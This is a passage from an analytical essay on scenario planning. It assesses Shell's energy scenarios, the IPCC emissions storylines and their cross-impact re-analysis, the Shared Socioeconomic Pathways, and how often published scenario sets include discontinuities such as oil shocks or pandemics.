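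Britain was still unprepared. The think tank recommended keeping coal mines open, building power stations that could burn either coal or oil, and raising electricity prices to cover costs. Few of these measures could have had much effect in five months. In December 1973 Shell's head of planning, Jimmy Davidson, presented the company's proposals in Whitehall. He later recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk. In the first draft of its study on saving energy, the think tank concluded that saving energy offered "no solution to the immediate crisis".

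Turnbull explains that Shell urged governments to save oil because it feared state takeovers of the oil trade, both in the exporting countries and at home. If consumers showed that they could manage with less oil, OPEC would lose some of its power and ministers would have less reason to intervene. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) argues that persuasion was central to the scenarios throughout. In the 1974 pair, for example, free trade and multinational companies brought prosperity in "Belle Epoque", while government control and rivalry brought stagnation in "World of Internal Contradictions". Planners also used scenarios to look for conflicts of interest within OPEC, and concluded that Africa was a more promising place to explore than the Middle East.

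Outsiders were eager to listen after the embargo. When Jefferson and a colleague called at the US Federal Energy Agency in March 1975, officials asked them to come back that afternoon and gathered nearly 250 people to hear them. But a planner who wants ministers to act has reason to describe the crisis vividly and to choose a remedy that suits the company. Such a warning can still be accurate, as this one largely was, but it is weaker evidence of a neutral search for possible futures.

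### Nuclear power

Shell's planners predicted the change in oil prices by studying governments, but they had more trouble with technology. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy, partly because total energy demand was 15 to 22 per cent lower than in the others. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Davidson later recalled that the early scenario work had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out its share in 1981.

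The planners remained optimistic about nuclear power for some time after the purchase. In October 1974 they estimated that sources other than fossil fuels would grow from 30 per cent of electricity in 1973 to 42 or 45 per cent by 1980, depending on the scenario. Nuclear power supplied 4 per cent in 1973. If hydroelectric dams and the other sources kept their 26 per cent, nuclear power had to reach 16 to 19 per cent by 1980. Its share of the world's electricity that year was below 10 per cent. In January 1976 the planners expected nuclear power to approach half of all electricity by 1990. In 1990 it supplied about 17 per cent of the world's electricity, and less than a quarter even in the industrial countries.

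Wack's own idea of predetermined elements could have exposed the first of these errors. A nuclear plant takes roughly six to ten years to build, so nearly every reactor that could run by 1980 was already under construction in October 1974, and the planners could have counted them. Jefferson reports that some people at Shell had already pointed in 1971 to the long construction times, safety and the difficulty of connecting reactors to the grid.

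The planners corrected the error in stages over successive books. In June 1975 they dismissed the world's alternative energy programmes as "empty words and paper tigers". The January 1976 book, written three years after Shell bought into the nuclear industry, was optimistic but included a "nuclear disappointment" case with higher demand for oil and coal. By June 1978 the planners had concluded that long construction times ruled out any significant advance in nuclear power.

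Shell's planners correctly warned that oil would become expensive, and by the time it did, Shell had already invested in nuclear power as a substitute. This turned out to be the wrong preparation, because the investment depended on what a new kind of reactor would cost, and the planners' understanding of Iran and Saudi Arabia did not help them estimate that.

### Solar power

Solar power is the planners' best result on technology. In January 1977 they wrote a set of scenarios for the year 2000 in which they picked solar panels as the non-oil source most likely to challenge coal and nuclear power. They thought that panels might cost a tenth as much in 2000 as in 1985, and that solar power would have no major impact before the first few decades of the twenty-first century. Their estimates for each source, in 1976 dollars per barrel of oil equivalent, were:

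| Source | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Solar panels in 2000 | $12–40 |
| Energy crops | $40 |
| Straw | $50 |
| Wind | $50 |
| Wave and ocean thermal power | $60 |

Shell's planners singled out solar power and said why it would win. They suggested that its cost would fall to a tenth in fifteen years, or by about 14 per cent a year, but panel prices fell by only about half between 1985 and 2000 and did not reach a tenth of their 1985 level until the early 2010s. The planners were about right on when solar power would have a major impact. They were wrong to think that only solar power would become much cheaper, since onshore wind cost about as little by 2020.

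In 1992 Shell's planners wrote two scenarios running to 2020. In one of them, "New Frontiers", economies opened up and grew quickly, and by 2020 solar panels and other renewable sources produced electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels in many places. By 2020, new solar plants in sunny countries were in fact cheaper than new coal or gas plants. The scenario included this change and came very close on its timing, 28 years ahead.

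Shell's planners were less bold in 2001 than in 1992. In "Dynamics as Usual", one of their two energy scenarios of 2001, wind and solar power grew by about 20 per cent a year for two decades, or roughly 38-fold, and then stalled, with solar panels confined to niche markets. Wind came close to that growth, but solar capacity grew several hundredfold between 2000 and 2020, and then kept growing. Shell's foresight therefore looks better or worse depending on whether one quotes the 1992 book or the 2001 one. With dozens of rounds of scenarios to choose from, a single match is weak evidence of foresight. The 1977 and 1992 books together are better evidence, because the planners twice named the right technology for the right period.

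Shell did not profit much from being right about renewable power. In 2008, one of its two current scenarios had renewable power growing rapidly. In March 2009 *The Guardian* reported that the company was dropping wind, solar and hydroelectric power in favour of biofuels, just as solar prices were about to plunge. Leaving may have been sensible, because the fall in prices ruined many panel manufacturers. A company can foresee that a technology will become cheap without knowing whether it can make money from it, and the scenario books gave managers little help with that question.

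### Iran and the dissenters

The scenario team was often divided. Wack and Edward Newland, its most senior members, took the optimistic "Belle Epoque" seriously, while most of their colleagues thought "World of Internal Contradictions" more realistic. The colleagues were right about growth, which stayed low. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) write in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that the lowest growth anyone had expected before 1973 had become the highest anyone hoped for.

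On a flight across the Atlantic in March 1976, it struck Jefferson that opposition would eventually bring down the Shah of Iran. Only one colleague, Hans DuMoulin, agreed. "Relapse", one of the 1977 scenarios, included Middle Eastern conflict among several outside shocks, but that description fits many events. In June 1978 the planners mentioned a political "accident" such as a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. The Shah fled in January 1979, and the price of oil more than doubled by 1981.

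The 1978 reference barely passes the test of inclusion. The book mentioned Iran seven months before the Shah fell, but only as an example in a list of possible accidents, with no account of what would follow. Jefferson blames Wack and Newland, whom the paper calls "incorrigible optimists", for ignoring years of more pessimistic work by colleagues. Neither could reply, and Jefferson admits that the prediction was only a hunch. An April 1979 paper by DuMoulin and another colleague, John Eyre, gives it some support by hinting at trouble ahead, but by then the Shah had gone.

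The episode shows that writing scenarios by discussion can lose a minority view. Two people expected the break, but only a phrase of their view reached the finished book. If each expert had filled in a separate matrix, as some users of cross-impact balance do, the disagreement would have been recorded. But someone would first have had to list the Shah's fall as a factor, and in 1976 most of the team would probably have thought it too unlikely to include.

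### Hits and misses after 1980

Shell's planners did better on the next price shock than on the famous one. Their mid-1980s scenario "Next Wave" suggested that oil might fall to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. The price dropped from the high twenties to near $10 for a time in 1986, and was around $18 in 1987. The scenario thus included the fall, got its timing right and came close on its size. Jefferson still complains that the team did not focus on the collapse early enough, and points to a November 1979 scenario for Shell's European business, for which Jefferson was responsible, in which prices rose sharply, fell and then recovered modestly.

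The political record is uneven. Shell's 1998 scenario "People Power" correctly had the European Union ratifying the Kyoto climate treaty and the United States not ratifying it. Cornelius and colleagues also count the collapse of the Soviet Union as a success, but the 1982 scenario they describe had Central and Eastern Europe opening up gradually because it needed foreign technology and consumer goods. This is at most a partial success, because a gradual opening is different from a superpower disappearing within a few years. Cornelius and colleagues admit that Shell underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism.

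The planners also described at least one discontinuity that has not happened. In the other energy scenario of 2001, "The Spirit of the Coming Age", hydrogen fuel cells became a major source of heat and power after 2025. Jefferson remembers that enthusiasm for hydrogen was at a peak in 2001 and quickly faded. Like the nuclear forecasts, this scenario reflected what the industry was excited about at the time.

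Shale gas was a more serious miss. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked at Shell, used the American gas market to show how scenarios could help a company decide when to invest. They imagined a firm that had found gas in West Africa in the mid-1990s. The American price averaged $2.0 per million British thermal units from 1991 to 1999, too low to pay for liquefying the gas and shipping it there. From 2000 to the start of 2005 it averaged $4.6. They argued that scenarios could have helped the firm anticipate this rise and build the whole supply chain, and that America would need far more imported gas.

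Within a few years drillers had learned to extract gas cheaply from shale, and American prices fell back below $3 in 2012. By 2016 companies were exporting liquefied gas from the Gulf coast. The 2005 article had listed shale among several domestic sources that cost considerably more than ordinary gas. In the terms of formal scenario methods, it included the factor but omitted the state that mattered, cheap shale gas. The article explained one break after the event and assumed the new conditions would last, shortly before another break reversed them.

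By 2007 Shell had added a large computer model of the world energy market to its scenario work. Wilkinson and Kupers list three events over the next few years that did not fit the model: the financial crisis of 2008, the shale boom, and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They blame "model lock-in", meaning that people find it hard to change a model's basic assumptions and easy to trust its calculations. The model was still useful in the financial crisis. Planners had already used it to simulate a deep recession, so they could show executives credible recession scenarios within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers.

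### Whether the scenarios changed what Shell did

Andersson reports that Wack later claimed the "Rapids" scenarios of 1972 had let Shell foresee the oil price rise. Both Jefferson and Cornelius et al. date the Rapids to 1974, after the shock. The ideas may well be older than the label, but readers of the famous version can easily mistake a description of the crisis for a prediction.

Cornelius and colleagues make the boldest claim about results. They write that the oil shock scenario let Shell respond quickly to the embargo and raised its margins to the top of its peer group. They also report that Shell's market value was 35 per cent below Exxon's in 1970 and 25 per cent above it by the end of 1994. Shell's value relative to Exxon's therefore grew by a factor of 1.92 in 24 years, or about 2.8 per cent a year. Many things could produce a difference of that size, including oil finds in the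 North Sea, where Shell and Exxon were partners, and differences in the two firms' spending. Exxon is also an awkward comparison because, according to Fosbrook, Shell started thinking about the long term partly because it learned that Exxon was working with the Hudson Institute's ideas.

Fosbrook traces Wack's reputation as a visionary to business publishing. DuMoulin and Eyre's 1979 paper and a 1980 article by André Bénard, a Shell managing director, described the scenarios as a fairly ordinary business tool and did not mention Wack. Later, Napier Collyns, a former member of the scenario team who was doing public relations for Shell in New York, arranged for *Harvard Business Review* to publish Wack's articles and suggested the story to a book editor. The journalist Art Kleiner wrote it, then ghostwrote books for two other Shell planners. This evidence explains why Shell's scenarios became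 more famous than those of other companies, but it does not show that the story is false.

Andersson treats the story of Shell's foresight as a myth and sees the scenarios mainly as a way for Shell to influence how others imagined the future of oil. On this reading, the scenarios could still have had real effects, since a company that sends its planners to brief governments is acting on its scenarios. Turnbull welcomes Fosbrook's scepticism but reports that Wack's papers show the forecasts did influence Shell. For example, Shell's leaders decided to warn governments after seeing the crisis scenario.

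Jefferson's examples of influence are more modest and mostly concern investments that Shell avoided. In 1975 Jefferson persuaded planners in the chemicals business that rising orders came from customers restocking rather than from a real recovery. In 1981 Jefferson used the "Hard Times" scenario to talk Shell's European refiners out of expanding. These are plausible uses, and a warning of slow growth was good advice in both years. But an economist with an ordinary forecast could have given the same warning, and the only evidence for either case is Jefferson's own account.

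Wilkinson and Kupers conclude that scenarios written for a particular project or country improved Shell's decisions directly, while the global ones did so "only indirectly". An article in strategy+business that praises Wack also concedes that Shell, like most companies, found it hard to turn the stories into decisions. Testing these judgements would require Shell's investment papers as well as its scenarios. Two former members of the scenario team, Collyns and Wilkinson, supplied the only public archive of its work, which is held at Oxford. Fosbrook warns that the archive leaves even the planning group's daily work uncertain.

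## Whether systematic search finds futures that experts leave out

Shell's record cannot show what a formal search of the same factors would have found. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published emissions scenarios that experts had first written as stories. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used cross-impact balance in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* to check whether those stories were internally consistent and whether the experts had left any out.

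### Four storylines and forty scenarios

The panel's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* covered the years to 2100. Its writers crossed two uncertainties, much as a Shell-style team would, and gave each corner of the grid a storyline:

| | The world grows together | Regions go their own way |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic growth comes first** | A1: fast growth, new technology spreads quickly, population peaks around 2050 | A2: slower and uneven growth, population keeps rising |
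| **The environment comes first** | B1: a shift to services and clean technology | B2: local solutions and moderate growth |

Six modelling teams then turned the storylines into 40 numerical scenarios. They divided the A1 storyline by energy supply, because a fast-growing world might run on fossil fuels, on other sources or on a balance of the two. The panel called all 40 scenarios "equally valid" and gave none a probability.

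Weimer-Jehle and colleagues treat this as the landmark use of a procedure in which a group writes stories and computer models supply the numbers. They also report the complaint that the models had become very sophisticated while the stories remained simple, although a society is at least as hard to analyse as a climate.

### How the storylines scored

Schweizer and Kriegler broke the storylines into factors such as population, income, policy direction, energy intensity (energy used per unit of economic output) and carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy). Their scores for how these factors influence one another came from published research instead of a workshop. A computer then built a very large number of combinations and ranked them by internal consistency.

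The four storylines varied widely in consistency. Schweizer explains in *Energy Fellowship Report* that some described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable, transitional worlds. Futures with very high carbon intensity were perfectly consistent, and stayed so when Schweizer changed individual scores. Their emissions might exceed those in the panel's report. Schweizer and Kriegler concluded that the panel's set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive development.

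A1T, the version of A1 that ran mostly on non-fossil energy, became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of environmental policy on the energy system. Under the original scores, it was an awkward combination because it needed the energy system to become clean with little to drive the change.

The carbon-intensive futures still appeared after the scores were changed, which is important because a one-point change can add or remove a future, as the solar example showed. Schweizer also inferred that the panel's scenarios were not equally plausible as long-term trends. This is harder to accept, because a consistency score is not a probability, and a world in transition can be quite likely at any given date.

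### Emissions after 2000

Schweizer reported that the re-analysis "anticipated" observations that global emissions were tracking the highest rates the panel had considered. But those observations were published between 2006 and 2008, and Schweizer did the work during a fellowship from 2008 to 2010, when China's coal boom was already well known in the field. The analysis might have given the same result if someone had run it in 2000.

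The table compares carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in the panel's six illustrative scenarios with actual emissions, in billions of tonnes. The 2025 scenario figures are midpoints between the panel's figures for 2020 and 2030.

| Scenario | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A1, balanced energy | 35 | 48 |
| A1, fossil-intensive | 32 | 47 |
| A1, mostly non-fossil (A1T) | 31 | 41 |
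| A2 | 31 | 45 |
| B1 | 31 | 39 |
| B2 | 29 | 35 |
| **What happened** | **33** | **38** |

In 2010 emissions were higher than in five of the six scenarios, but by 2025 they were lower than in five of the six and closest to B1, the storyline of clean technology and services. Coal use followed a similar course, growing by about 70 per cent by weight from 2000 to 2013, mostly because of China, but by only about 10 per cent from 2013 to 2024.

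An identity that energy researchers use shows where the change came from:

emissions = population × income per person × energy intensity × carbon intensity.

The first three terms multiply to give total energy use, so carbon intensity grows at roughly the growth rate of emissions minus that of energy use. From 2000 to 2010 energy use grew by about 2.5 per cent a year and emissions by about 2.8 per cent, so carbon intensity rose by about 0.3 per cent a year. From 2013 to 2023 energy use grew by about 1.4 per cent a year and emissions by about 0.6 per cent, so carbon intensity fell by about 0.8 per cent a year.

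The emphasis on highly carbon-intensive futures therefore suited the first decade but not the second. Schweizer and Kriegler published in October 2012, about a year before the coal boom ended. Their method gives no dates, so the slowdown does not refute their result, and a return to coal later in the century would still fit it. But the re-analysis came too late to anticipate the boom, and it did not anticipate the slowdown. It did widen the set of futures that a careful planner should consider, and it showed which ones the panel had covered thinly.

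The result for A1T has held up better. Solar and wind power did become cheap, with a great deal of government support, notably in Germany and China. The re-analysis showed that a low-carbon future depended heavily on policy, which was easy to miss because the panel labelled A1T a scenario without climate policy.

### Who left out the coal

Another explanation for the gap in the panel's set has little to do with how experts think. The panel's member governments approve the summary for policymakers in a plenary session. For the ETH Zurich thesis *Why six baseline scenarios?*, Girod (2006) studied how the set came about by interviewing scenario experts and report authors and examining the archive of review comments. The writing team had two fossil-heavy groups within A1, one based on coal (A1C) and one on oil and gas (A1G). The final plenary merged them into a single "fossil-intensive" group.

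The IPCC confirms that the merger happened during the approval of the summary. The illustrative figures for the merged group came from an oil-and-gas scenario, so readers of the summary alone found no separate coal scenario for a fast-growing world. The full report still had one, and the IPCC lists three modelling teams that had each produced a coal scenario for A1. The experts had thought of the coal future, so Schweizer and Kriegler cannot fairly be read as showing that intuition missed it altogether.

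However, the same plenary also made fossil fuels more visible. Without it, according to Girod, the report would have recommended a minimum set of only four scenarios, one for each storyline, and none would have been the fossil-intensive version of A1. Earlier, the first draft of the panel's 1992 scenarios had proposed one central case, and the writers added others after governments asked for them.

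The merger also cannot explain the part of the finding that concerns the full report. If some consistent futures have higher emissions than any the report discusses, the gap existed before the plenary met. So the omissions came partly from politics, which affected the summary, and partly from the experts' own choices, which affected the full report. The published evidence does not show how much each contributed.

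Girod objected that the set was too wide at the low end. The panel's scenarios covered a larger range of future decarbonisation than 75 baseline scenarios in the literature. Girod thought emissions in A1T and B1 were too low for scenarios presented as having no climate policy, because they assumed measures such as extra research on non-fossil energy. The scenario writers had also avoided naming the storylines, mainly because they feared that governments would not agree on the names. Calling B1 "sustainability" would have made it easier for readers to see that it assumed active policy.

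Girod reached a similar conclusion about A1T six years before Schweizer and Kriegler, by asking the people involved and reading the archive. The agreement between such different methods makes the conclusion more credible, but it also weakens the case that a formal search was needed to find it.

### A million and a half combinations

Climate researchers replaced the old storylines with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five worlds that differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard to adapt to a changed climate. This time, one group used the formal method of cross-impact balance during the design, before the stories were settled, to work out what each world might contain.

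The researchers sent a survey to 74 experts in 2011, asking which factors mattered most, and 25 replied in time. Income per person came first, chosen by 84 per cent, followed by extreme poverty and population. The researchers kept thirteen factors, including energy technology, the quality of governance and a society's capacity to innovate. Each factor could follow a low, medium or high trend, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. A full matrix requires 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 scores.

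Nineteen experts supplied the scores, each covering only the part of the matrix they knew about. Those who attended a workshop filled in 108 scores in an hour or less, about one every half minute. The researchers then kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations, roughly one in 1,600, and sorted them into the five worlds.

All five worlds had some consistent combinations, but 850 of the 1,000 fell into the three in which both challenges were low, both medium or both high. The other 150 fell into the two mixed worlds, where one challenge is severe and the other mild. This is a weakness of ranking by consistency if the aim is to find surprises. Good things tend to support one another in the scores, so the ranking favours futures in which conditions improve or worsen together. *Telling better stories* (Kemp-Benedict, 2012), a commentary on the 2012 re-analysis, had recommended combining the method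 with techniques that ensure diverse scenarios.

The most interesting futures were in the mixed worlds. In one, innovation was strong and energy became clean, but poor governance kept many people from sharing the benefits. The experts had scored governance as a strong influence on education, farming and poverty, so a weak state could hold people back even when technology advanced quickly. The researchers had split the scores into two panels to test how much the choice of experts mattered. Both panels linked weak governance to difficulty in adapting, but they disagreed about what innovation did, so the more surprising half of the result depended on which panel's scores the computer used.

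Little of the matrix appears in the pathways that climate researchers now use. The five-part framework existed before the analysis, and expert groups wrote the official narratives, which appeared in a journal article in 2017. The fourth official pathway describes a divided world with good technology, but the fifth is close to the opposite of what the matrix gave. In the official version, rapid growth and fast technological progress run on fossil fuels, whereas in the matrix many trends continued as before and weak innovation kept carbon intensity high. The exercise did not determine which five futures climate modellers would study, but it shows that researchers can apply a formal search on this scale, and its survey is a useful record of what experts thought important.

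### From many futures to a few

Energy studies more generally also describe only a few futures in detail, even when they generate many. Among the 16 studies that Weimer-Jehle and colleagues compared, a German project used cross-impact balance to produce 1,725 storylines for statistical analysis, then examined four in detail. Another produced 25 and also examined four. Some of the studies that used discussion or two axes ended up with four too. The formal teams could say what the other futures looked like, but they still gave readers only four in detail.

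Forecasters can also widen a range without searching through combinations. In a second study from the same fellowship, Schweizer estimated the highest and lowest plausible demand for electricity in the United States in 2050 by listing reasons why it might be very high or very low. Widespread use of long-range plug-in hybrid cars alone could add about 40 per cent to a simple projection of past trends, while efficiency could avoid 40 per cent of expected demand. This range was much wider than that of the government's Annual Energy Outlook, which allowed for little technological change by 2030.

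This resembles the backward logic that Wright and Goodwin proposed for intuitive teams, and it needed no matrix, though it had the usual gap. Schweizer's high case included cars, heating, air conditioning, desalination and industry, but the new uses Schweizer described did not include data centres, which have become one of the main reasons American demand is growing again.

Song, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, recommend checking the assumptions of energy transition scenarios for consistency before running models on them. They point out that many scenarios combine rapid electrification with grids, regulations and public attitudes that would struggle to keep up. They did not score any published scenario, so their paper does not add to the evidence from the two climate exercises.

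Their examples also relate to the objection that inconsistency can be a sign of change under way. Grids, rules and public opinion usually lag when a technology improves quickly, so an analyst would do better to flag inconsistent combinations than to delete them.

### How much energy can say about sudden change

Energy is an easy case for a formal method. Power stations, pipelines and refineries last for decades, so much of the energy system of ten years from now already exists. Researchers also have long records of fuel use and prices. The emissions identity removes part of the closed-list problem, because every possible path for emissions is some combination of its four terms. It includes the possibility that carbon intensity will fall, even if the analyst doesn't see why it would. No such equation exists for the effects of an unfamiliar technology, where the factors may be unknown.

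The energy system surprised the experts even though they had good data and its equipment changes slowly. After only ten years, emissions in 2010 were near the top of the illustrative range, and then carbon intensity changed direction. There is therefore little reason to expect scenario writers to predict the timing of a faster break more accurately. Even if they had succeeded with energy, that would have told us little about technologies that can spread in a year or two.

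Another difficulty is that some breaks cannot be undone. Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, warn that tracing how an inconsistent future would change makes sense only for factors that can return to an earlier state, such as economic growth. In the van maker's matrix, the computer might move from "battery cost collapses" to "battery cost stays high" because the other factors favour expensive batteries, even though manufacturers would still know how to make cheap ones.

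Their own example used three reversible factors from the pathway exercise (population, income and education), with 27 possible combinations. One of these was a trap of high population, low income and little education. When every ill-fitting factor changed at once, only the trap itself ended there. When only the worst-fitting factor changed at each step, six combinations did. The update rule thus matters a great deal even for three slow social trends, and it also decided the outcome in the solar example.

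Analysts can fix part of this. The simulated pathways in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* allow for limits on which states may follow which, so a modeller could rule out the battery becoming expensive again. The modeller would have to decide in advance which changes are permanent. That is simple for a battery chemistry but much harder for a technology's price or market share, which a shortage or a new law might reverse.

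## Whether published scenario sets contain breaks at all

Shell and the climate panel left unusually full records, so they may not be typical. Finding out how often ordinary exercises contain a break requires checking many scenario sets. *The future shocks* (2005), by Philip van Notten, Sleegers and Marjolein van Asselt, compared 22 scenario studies and found a discontinuity in eleven.

They sorted the studies with a scheme that van Notten had helped to devise two years earlier, which covers a study's goal, process and content. For the eleven sets that contained a break, the European Environment Agency's review gives this split:

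| Feature of the study | Sets with a break |
|---|---|
| Process | 10 intuitive, 1 formal |
| Goal | 7 to raise awareness, 4 to show an audience what it could influence |
| Content | 7 with many interacting causes, 4 simple |

No study built on a computer model contained a break. In this scheme, a "formal" study follows a fixed procedure and relies on numbers or expert scores. The category includes simulation models as well as morphological and cross-impact analysis, so the result may reflect modellers' habits more than the method of searching through combinations.

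Ten of the studies with breaks were intuitive and one was formal, but whether this shows a difference between the methods depends on how many of the 22 studies were formal. If only two were, half of each group contained a break. If six were, the rates were one in six for formal studies and ten in sixteen for intuitive ones. Even that gap could be due to chance, since six studies picked at random from the 22 would include at most one with a break about 7 per cent of the time.

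A collection of American security studies suggests that using an intuitive method is not enough to produce scenarios with breaks. In 1999 the US Commission on National Security/21st Century, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, published *New World Coming*, with an addendum that examined 20 scenario studies of national security. Five followed Shell's procedure closely and six used variants of it. According to the Agency's review, all 20 tended to extend current concerns, and their writers rarely considered how events might combine into something startling. If the intuitive method reliably produced breaks, some of the eleven Shell-style studies should have stood out.

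### What counts as a break

The count also depends on what the reader accepts as a break. *Cloudy crystal balls* (Greeuw, van Asselt and colleagues, 2000) sorts surprises by how likely they seem. Some are unimaginable in advance, others are imaginable but improbable, such as a global nuclear war, or imaginable and probable, such as an oil price shock, and a few are certain to happen sometime, such as earthquakes.

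The reviewers examined 19 European and global scenario studies and found surprises in five, none of them improbable. The only item in the collection with improbable surprises was a book of prize-winning stories by teenagers. In one story, a pill keeps everyone on Earth alive for nine years. The reviewers thought the book's surprises were implausible.

Four of the 19 studies relied on models and had no workshops with outsiders, and none of the four contained a surprise. This agrees with van Notten's result, though the two reviews are not fully independent because van Asselt worked on both. But a fifth study, by the European Commission's energy department, combined models with workshops and included an oil price shock, so using a model doesn't prevent anyone from adding a break by hand.

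Some of these surprises can now be checked. In two of the five studies, northern Italy splits from the south, which hasn't happened. One of them, Smith's *Eurofutures* (1997), also has the partnership between France and Germany breaking up and, in another scenario, Britain leaving the European Union. Britain left 23 years later, so that scenario was right about a specific political break. The most striking technological surprise was in VISIONS, a project on Europe's next fifty years, where regulators license the first drugs that extend human life.

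Reviewers also disagree about whole sets. In 1995 the international Global Scenario Group began writing three families of futures. Present values and institutions spread in "Conventional Worlds", crises end in authoritarian rule or collapse in "Barbarization", and new kinds of society emerge in "Great Transitions". Greeuw and colleagues did not list this set among those with surprises, but later reviewers call it the only global set that puts discontinuity in the foreground. Both can be right, because Greeuw and colleagues looked for surprising events, whereas the Global Scenario Group wrote about societies that end up with a different structure. A yes-or-no count of breaks misses this difference and treats a tenfold fall in the price of a technology the same as a mild recession.

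### Continuity bias

In *Excluded futures*, Raskin and Swart (2020) call the shortage of breaks "continuity bias". They argue that nearly all the scenarios behind international policy on climate, energy and biodiversity stay within Conventional Worlds. The causes they give include political pressure on analysts to keep their findings acceptable to decision-makers, and reliance on economic and environmental models fitted to gradual past trends. Such models can produce high or low projections, but only smooth ones.

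Rothman and colleagues (2023), in *Global Discontinuity*, add two causes that lie in analysts' habits. Some analysts believe or hope that surprises average out over a long enough period. Scientists also expect strong evidence for extraordinary claims, which nobody can supply for an unprecedented event. Modellers wrote most of the stories for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, although the stories were supposed to cover what the models could not. During the design, some researchers asked for faster than expected technological change and others complained that the first storylines ran "like clockwork" to the end of the century, but neither had much effect.

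The best evidence that scenario writers leave breaks out on purpose comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report that set out its emissions scenarios explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from the literature. A later IPCC survey, in *Global Futures Scenarios*, found published futures that included economic collapse and population collapse through famine, disease or war. The writers knew such futures existed and had a rule against them, so a better method for thinking up futures would not have changed the outcome.

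Raskin and Swart are not neutral. Raskin led the writing of the Global Scenario Group's best-known report, and both want the world to follow its Great Transition. But Swart also co-edited the panel's emissions report, so the criticism comes partly from inside the panel.

Rothman and colleagues go further and call continuity "arguably the least plausible" future of all. The rates from AI Impacts allow a rough check. If each of thirty technological trends averages one large jump per thousand years, the expected number in a century is three, and the chance of none is about 5 per cent (e⁻³). At the pooled rate, which is five times lower, that chance is about 55 per cent. Rothman and colleagues are therefore probably right about global scenarios that run to 2100, once political and price shocks are added. For a ten-year plan that depends on three or four technologies, however, continuity is still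 the best single guess.

The bias is also less harmful for some purposes than others. After the financial crisis of 2008, many scenario analysts decided that such short-lived events would hardly affect long-term patterns. That view is reasonable for a climate modeller, since one bad year barely changes the temperature in 2100, but it would be disastrous for a bank.

The many published assessments are also less independent than their number suggests. Van Vuuren, Kok and colleagues (2012), in *Scenarios in Global Environmental Assessments*, found that many of them build on a limited set of scenario families. A survey that counts ten sets without a break has found only one if all ten borrow the same four storylines.

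### Government exercises in hindsight

What these sets leave out matters because officials use them. PBL's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019) describes a 2008 survey of Dutch government departments and research institutes in which more than 90 per cent of respondents were using scenarios.

*Energy scenario choices* (Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, 2016) compared old British energy scenarios with what happened. It examined how the scenario writers had picked a few futures out of the countless plausible ones, and whether those few captured the actual course of the energy system. It found that the choice followed the debates of the day, which fixed attention on certain issues and limited what anyone could learn. The scenarios dated from 1977 to 2002, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's report on the parent project. UKERC (2014) found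 a similar narrowness in the centre's own work, where futures in which Britain meets its climate goals dominated.

Trutnevyte and colleagues want analysts to focus less on the numbers they feed into models and more on structural change, such as shifts in who governs the energy system. Britain's switch to gas illustrates the reason. The government privatised the electricity industry in 1990, and a year later Europe lifted its limits on burning gas in power stations. Gas went from about 1 per cent of Britain's electricity in 1990 to nearly 40 per cent in 2000. An analyst who varied the price of gas but kept a state monopoly that favoured coal and nuclear power would have struggled to produce this outcome at any gas price. The switch was also close to a hidden break, because efficient gas turbines already existed but the rules restricted their use.

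Ten experts looked back over the previous two decades at a workshop in February 2026 for the Tyndall Centre's *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (2026). They thought that whoever commissioned a scenario set had largely fixed its limits before any modelling began, and that modellers had persistently overestimated carbon capture and underestimated renewable power and changes in demand. The hindsight of ten people is much weaker evidence than a scored comparison, but it shows a kind of failure that the surveys miss. Large-scale carbon capture would itself have been a break, so these sets did contain a discontinuity, but the wrong one, like Shell's scenarios of nuclear power and hydrogen.

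Security planners have a similar record. The Strategic Studies Institute of the US Army War College published an assessment of its own 1991 forecasts for 2010, in which the futurist Taylor described growing nuclear disarmament and a smaller army based mostly at home. The forecasts had not allowed for the speed of change under Gorbachev and Yeltsin, and many of these changes came about twenty years early, roughly when the forecasts appeared. The institute called the forecasts valid, which is generous. They included the changes, but an army that had planned to bring its troops home over two decades would have had to start at once.

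The Hart–Rudman commission did better at including breaks than the 20 studies it examined. Air Force Magazine's *New World Coming* (1999) quoted the commission's warning that over the next 25 years "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The commission had mostly feared weapons of mass destruction, not hijacked airliners, so it anticipated the scale of the attacks more closely than the means. Early in 2001 it had also proposed an agency for homeland security, but Congress created a department for that purpose only after the attacks.

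### The pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic shows even more clearly that including a break in scenarios is different from being prepared for it. Raskin and Swart present the pandemic as a vivid example of the discontinuity that assessments leave out, and Rothman and colleagues say that the pandemic scenarios it prompted will arrive too late to help.

This is fair to global environmental assessments but not to scenario writing in general. *Writing on the Wall* (van Notten, 2005) opens with examples of recent disruption, including the SARS and bird flu outbreaks. In 2010 the Rockefeller Foundation and the consultancy Global Business Network published four two-axis scenarios on technology and development. In one of them, "Lock Step", a new strain of influenza infects a fifth of the world's population in 2012 and kills eight million people in seven months. Governments impose quarantines and keep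 much of their new power afterwards.

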